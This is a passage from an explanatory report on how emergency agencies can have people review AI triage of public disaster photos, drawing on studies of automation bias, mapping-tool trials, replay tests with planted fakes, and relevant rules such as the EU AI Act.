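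The strictest design has a person approve every output before it reaches a map or a dispatcher. With 14 reviewers always on duty, each image waits a few minutes. Five reviewers cannot keep up, because they check 150 images an hour while about 417 arrive. By midnight 6,400 images are waiting, or another 43 hours of work. If the reviewers take images in order of arrival, they reach a photo from noon at about nine the next morning.

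The agency could let software put the urgent images first, but reviewers would then depend on its severity grades, and an image it wrongly graded as minor might wait for days. Removing duplicates is a safer way to save time. If the proportion of duplicates were the same as in Hurricane Dorian, 10,000 images would shrink to about 4,300, which would take 143 hours to check.

A lighter design sends people only the uncertain or high-stakes cases. If those make up 15% of the total, reviewers have 1,500 images to check. That is 50 hours of work, which two or three people on duty around the clock could manage. The design's weakness is that the software's own confidence determines which cases count as uncertain. In Zhang and Wang's location test, reviewing every answer with a confidence below 0.8 would have exposed only about 16% of the false claims that the models accepted. For high-stakes cases,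 the agency can ignore confidence and require a person to look at any image that could lead someone to move a team, close a road or stop a train.

The design that takes the least staff time is to use the outputs immediately and have a person audit a sample afterwards. Checking 200 random images takes less than seven hours. If the software put ten of the 200 in the wrong place, the agency can estimate that it misplaces between about 2% and 9% of all images. But an audit can't undo a wasted trip, and it is likely to miss rare problems. If ten of the 10,000 images are fabricated, there is an 82% chance that the sample contains none of them.

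| Design | Images checked | Hours | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every output | 10,000 | 333 | Those the reviewer accepts |
| A person sees uncertain or high-stakes cases | 1,500, for example | 50 | Confident errors on images that seem minor |
| A person audits a sample afterwards | 200 | 7 | Almost all of them |

PhotoMappers administrators check and approve each photo before release, which is feasible because a mission produces hundreds of photos rather than thousands. At two minutes each, checking the 457 photos from Hurricane Ian would take about 15 hours, on top of the much slower work of locating them.

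For 10,000 images, the most practical arrangement is probably selective review plus a small audit, which would take about 57 hours in total. The auditors should take many of their 200 images from those the software marked as irrelevant, because nobody else will open them. If they keep finding people in danger in those images, the agency's filter is too strict.

### Do reviewers correct the software or follow it?

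These hours are well spent only if reviewers notice the software's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors it causes, following wrong advice and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. The first happens when a volunteer approves the wrong street, and the second when a duty officer never opens a photo because the software ranked it low.

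People can also ignore good advice, as a trial with emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen found. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher on screen when it suspected a cardiac arrest. The researchers randomly showed some alerts and hid the others.

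The analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes with or without the alert. Yet across all the calls it processed, the software had detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers had recognised only 77.5%.

About 82% of the alerts were for patients who were not in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers may have learned to discount the alerts, although the trial didn't test why they ignored them. If they had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it can't rule out a small benefit.

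An experiment on identifying aircraft comes closer to checking images. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side. They then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

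In the easier rounds, where the picture held enough detail to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice and the public in 9.0%. Those rounds include ones in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as performance in practice rounds.

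They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret. The number of rounds analyzed is close to the expected total for easier rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which people's first answer was already right and they had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, but this information made almost no difference to the public. The cadets may have done better because of their training, but they also knew more about AI and took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The experiment still suggests telling reviewers how the software performed in tests. A PhotoMappers volunteer might check a suggested location more carefully after learning that the software's first choice was wrong for nearly half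 the flood photos.

The design of the review form can also encourage people to accept mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

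Many location forms would lead tired volunteers to approve too many suggested streets, because approving a street takes one click and rejecting it means searching for the right one. A better form would let a volunteer reject the suggestion with one click and pass the search to somebody else.

### When the software leaves a case to people

Sending people only the uncertain cases assumes that they will judge those cases as well as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians. Each chose treatments for nine patients with severe breathing problems, the first three without AI. For the other six, some clinicians saw every AI prediction, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

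Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI on conditions where the software was likely to mislead. Their accuracy was 50% when they saw its predictions and 55% when it deferred to them. The gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but the mix of errors clearly changed. When the software deferred, clinicians left 42% of the conditions that needed treatment untreated, compared with 31% without AI, and gave unnecessary treatment about as often.

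Some clinicians may have taken the lack of an answer from the software as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. A reviewer who receives a flood photo marked "uncertain" could likewise assume that there is little to find. The share of conditions left untreated rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools, compared with 2 points among those who had. The groups were too small for a firm comparison, but letting reviewers practise on deferred cases before a disaster would make sense.

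Jabbour and colleagues also used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, an advantage that no emergency agency would have. Deployed software would sometimes show wrong predictions made with high confidence.

None of these experiments used disaster photos, and the size of the effect on PhotoMappers volunteers is unknown. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Most of the clearest findings came from people with no stake in the task, such as online workers paid to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker for experts doing something close to their real jobs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, concludes that the effect of hurrying may depend on the task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the interface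 and people's accountability also appear to matter.

One remedy with fairly good support is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's answer. This reduces their reliance on it, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews. For a photo, that could mean finding the street from scratch. This takes far longer than two minutes, so an agency would have to reserve it for images that could lead it to send a team. For the rest, the form could include a quicker question, such as which town the photo appears to show.

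Explanations are a less dependable remedy for over-reliance. They reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. A reviewer can easily check an explanation that points to a sign in the photo, but a paragraph about regional architecture is harder to check and may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

### What Centaur VGI measured

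Human review also has to be faster than doing the work by hand to justify using the software. Centaur VGI tested this for volunteered geographic information (VGI), which is map data that the public contributes. In the Centaur system, a machine proposes a building's outline on a satellite image, and a volunteer approves, edits or rejects it.

*Centaur VGI* (Watkinson, Huck and Harris, 2021) describes a test with 34 people from the University of Manchester, most of whom had volunteered at a mapping event before. Each participant spent ten minutes mapping with Centaur and ten minutes drawing buildings by hand on an existing platform, in random order. Centaur's machine-generated outlines came from a ready-made set for Uganda. The researchers recorded how many buildings people mapped and planned to count false and missed buildings by comparing the maps with the satellite images. A 15-item questionnaire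 gave each platform a usability score out of 60.

*Centaur VGI* (Watkinson, Huck and Harris, 2022), a second paper, gives the full evaluation and reports that the shared system was easier to use, quicker and more accurate for most users. This is good evidence that people and software can divide a mapping job sensibly. But while a volunteer can check a building outline by looking at the building in the picture, checking where a flood photo came from requires comparing it with other pictures. Neither task tests whether the scene is real.

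A later test of a similar tool had the opposite result. *User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* (Štampach, 2025) had 26 people map buildings for 45 minutes with AI help and 45 minutes without it.

| Mappers | By hand: buildings a minute | With fAIr: buildings a minute | By hand: share correct | With fAIr: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2.89 | 2.08 | 79.28% | 80.41% |
| Experienced | 5.69 | 1.84 | 93.45% | 75.38% |
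| All | 4.23 | 1.97 | 86.08% | 78.22% |

Experienced mappers lost about two-thirds of their speed when they switched from the manual editor JOSM to the first version of fAIr, and the share of buildings they mapped incorrectly rose from about 7% to 25%. This was partly because JOSM has good tools for drawing buildings, while fAIr often merged neighbouring houses into one shape that people then had to fix. In another comparison, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which coordinates volunteer mapping for aid work and proposed fAIr, found that AI help made beginners much faster without significantly affecting quality. Its advanced mappers slowed down a little at first and then became more efficient.

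The benefit therefore depends on the tool, the alternative and the user. PhotoMappers' most skilled volunteers could, like Štampach's experienced mappers, be slower with a shortlist than with their own methods. An agency should time its own people before assuming that a check takes two minutes.

### Rules for particular failures

A fabricated image probably does the most harm when it pulls a busy team away from a real emergency. Before diverting such a team, the officer should look for independent corroboration, such as a river gauge reading or a call from the same street. This check needs a time limit, perhaps ten minutes, after which the officer decides with the information available. It shouldn't delay an idle boat when people may be on a roof.

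Reports of blocked roads deserve the same check. Ryan (2026), in *Disaster disinformation is bulldozing the community trust we rely on*, writes that false reports of closures hindered rescuers during the 2018 floods in Kerala, India, and that emergency operations halted amid rumours, including one that a dam was about to burst. The piece is a short opinion article and doesn't count the delays. Its Kerala examples are rumours that spread on WhatsApp, and it doesn't mention images in them.

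A real bridge may be about to fail while an officer waits for corroboration, so precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse should need less evidence. For example, controllers can slow the trains, and a boat crew can get ready or move closer. Each precaution should end at a set time unless someone renews it, so that trains don't run slowly all night because someone forgot to lift a restriction after a hoax. A text message to a whole city is also cheap, but it shouldn't qualify for the lower standard of evidence because nobody can take it back once people have read it.

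A single pin on a map doesn't show how often the software's first choice is wrong. Reviewers should see several candidate places, the pictures that support each one, and how far apart the candidates are. If ten candidates all lie in one neighbourhood, a patrol could search it, but if they are spread across three counties, they are no basis for sending anyone. Making the list much longer would help only a little. In the PhotoMappers test by Li and colleagues, extending the list from ten candidates to about 23 (the top 1% of the gallery) raised the share of photos with the right place on the list by eight percentage points, to 77.46%.

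Yin and colleagues list duplicate content among the problems that limit the use of crowdsourced images in an emergency. The software should group copies and count them as one source, so nobody mistakes reposts for corroboration. It should do the same with different photos from one account. Grouping is safer than deleting because a repost may include details the original lacks, such as the street name.

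The software should send doubtful pleas for help to a person and never delete them. Each plea needs a maximum waiting time, because leaving it at the back of a queue that nobody finishes has the same effect as deleting it. On an overloaded day, a reviewer could spend 20 seconds on each plea, looking only for an address or a sign of immediate danger, and return later to those with neither.

After a mistake, the agency needs to find out whether the software, the reviewer or the original post was at fault. It can do that only if it kept the original file, because screenshots lose metadata and enhanced copies may change how the damage looks. The log should also record which version of the software ran, what it suggested, what the reviewer saw and decided, and what the crew found on arrival. In a war, few people should have access to these records, which could help someone find the photographers.

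Finally, the software will sometimes be unavailable. Because of downtime, the Copenhagen system processed only 74.7% of the emergency calls that came in during the trial, even without a hurricane to disrupt it. Agencies should therefore have a manual procedure and practise it. Ten people can check about 2,400 images in an eight-hour shift, so the procedure should set which images to open first when 10,000 are waiting, for example those with an address in the caption.

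### Replaying a past disaster with fakes added

High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show that a tool will improve an agency's decisions. The Copenhagen software detected cardiac arrests better than dispatchers did, but it made little or no difference to what they recognised. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment also shows that a test that leaves people out can overestimate accuracy. A simulation that assumed clinicians were unaffected when the software deferred to them would have predicted 62% accuracy, but the researchers measured 55%.

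A more useful test would replay a past flood. The agency gives duty officers the public images, emergency calls, gauge readings and patrol reports from that flood at the pace they originally came in. The officers shouldn't have worked on the flood, or they will remember which streets were under water. The testers mix in fabricated images of particular bridges and houses, misattributed photos from earlier floods, and reposts of both. The test runs on a closed system so that it doesn't start rumours.

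Similar teams work through the same flood, some with the AI tool and some without it. Another team could work without any public images. The testers compare the trips each team orders with what later proved to be true. They count how many decisions the images changed for better or worse, and how many minutes people in danger lost or gained.

Suppose the replay has 40 genuine emergencies and ten fabricated ones. A strict setup stops eight of the fakes but delays help to each genuine emergency by six minutes. A quick setup stops five and delays help by one minute. Each wasted trip occupies a team for 45 minutes.

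| | Strict setup | Quick setup |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that send out a team | 2 | 5 |
| Team time wasted | 90 minutes | 225 minutes |
| Total delay to genuine emergencies | 240 minutes | 40 minutes |

The strict setup catches a larger share of the fakes, but the quick setup would lose less time overall (265 minutes against 330), even if every minute a team wasted kept someone else waiting for a minute. The strict setup would lose less time only if a wasted trip took longer than about 67 minutes. If the agency tested only for the share of fakes caught, it would choose the wrong setup.

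Replays have limits. If none of 20 fabricated images leads to a dispatch, the true dispatch rate for such images could still be as high as 14%. The Copenhagen researchers calculated that they needed 712 cardiac arrests to detect a ten-point difference reliably, and few agencies could stage a replay of that size. Officers who know they are being tested may also be unusually suspicious. The software may have been trained on photos of a famous flood, which would make its location estimates look more accurate in a replay than they will be in a new disaster.

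Running the software silently during a real disaster avoids some of these problems. The agency logs the software's suggestions without showing them to anyone, much as the Copenhagen trial hid half its alerts, and then compares the log with what crews found. This tests the software on new images without putting anyone at risk. It can't measure how officers would react to the suggestions, so it doesn't remove the need for a replay. Nobody appears to have published either kind of test on public disaster images that include fabricated ones.

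### What agencies and laws already require

Several organisations have parts of these rules, usually as their own practice, though none were written for AI triage of public images. PhotoMappers requires an administrator to check each photo and keep fakes out. Network Rail's protocols combine a quick precaution with a search for other evidence, and Buena Vista County in Iowa doesn't let a resident's photo set off its sirens. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's standards for protection work, organisations should show that a technology is safe and effective before they use it widely, which is close to requiring a test before deployment.

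The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement. It classes as high-risk any systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. Such systems must keep automatic logs and allow human oversight, and the Act mentions automation bias by name. Software that ranks flood photos for a dispatcher would probably fall under these rules, while a map that only gives managers an overview might not. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

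In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to provide human oversight. That instruction applies to FEMA but not to county emergency offices or volunteer projects, though they may be the ones sorting the photos.

Two military documents are more explicit about reviewers, though neither applies to a civilian rescue service. Kahn and colleagues cite a political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It says states should train the people who use such systems to understand their limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". A UN expert group's provisional text on autonomous weapons, from May 2025, also calls for measures against automation bias.

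Other rules govern what the public sees. Beaty points to a crisis mechanism in the EU's Digital Services Act, under which authorities can require large platforms to promote official information in an emergency. He also wants platforms to send fast-spreading posts to fact-checkers first. That makes sense for protecting the public, but dispatchers need a different order because they may send out a crew in response to a photo that only one person has seen. The IFRC says that responses to harmful information must be grounded in "legality, necessity and proportionality". An agency that automatically deleted doubtful pleas for help would struggle to show that this was necessary, since it could have moved them down the queue instead.

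### The objection that checks cost time

Many responders will object that every rule here takes time that a person stranded on a roof may not have. Beaty says of platforms' fact-checks that "'eventually right' is functionally wrong" in an emergency, and the same is true of an agency's own checks. If one officer spends five minutes checking each of 50 requests, the last caller waits more than four hours.

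Much of that delay is avoidable, because officers can check a report while crews prepare. If a boat crew needs 15 minutes to launch, an officer can spend five of them phoning a neighbour without delaying the rescue. If the neighbour reports a dry street, the crew stands down after five minutes instead of losing an hour. Officers can also skip any check whose result wouldn't change their decision, and software can group the reposts before anyone starts phoning.

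This doesn't help when there aren't enough people to make the calls. Two officers can make 24 five-minute checks in an hour, so if 50 requests arrive, 26 go unchecked. The agency should decide before the disaster how to handle those. If a team is free, it should go without waiting for a check. If every team is busy, the officer has to rank the unchecked requests by how many people each trip is likely to reach and how soon they need help, and accept that some trips will be for nothing.
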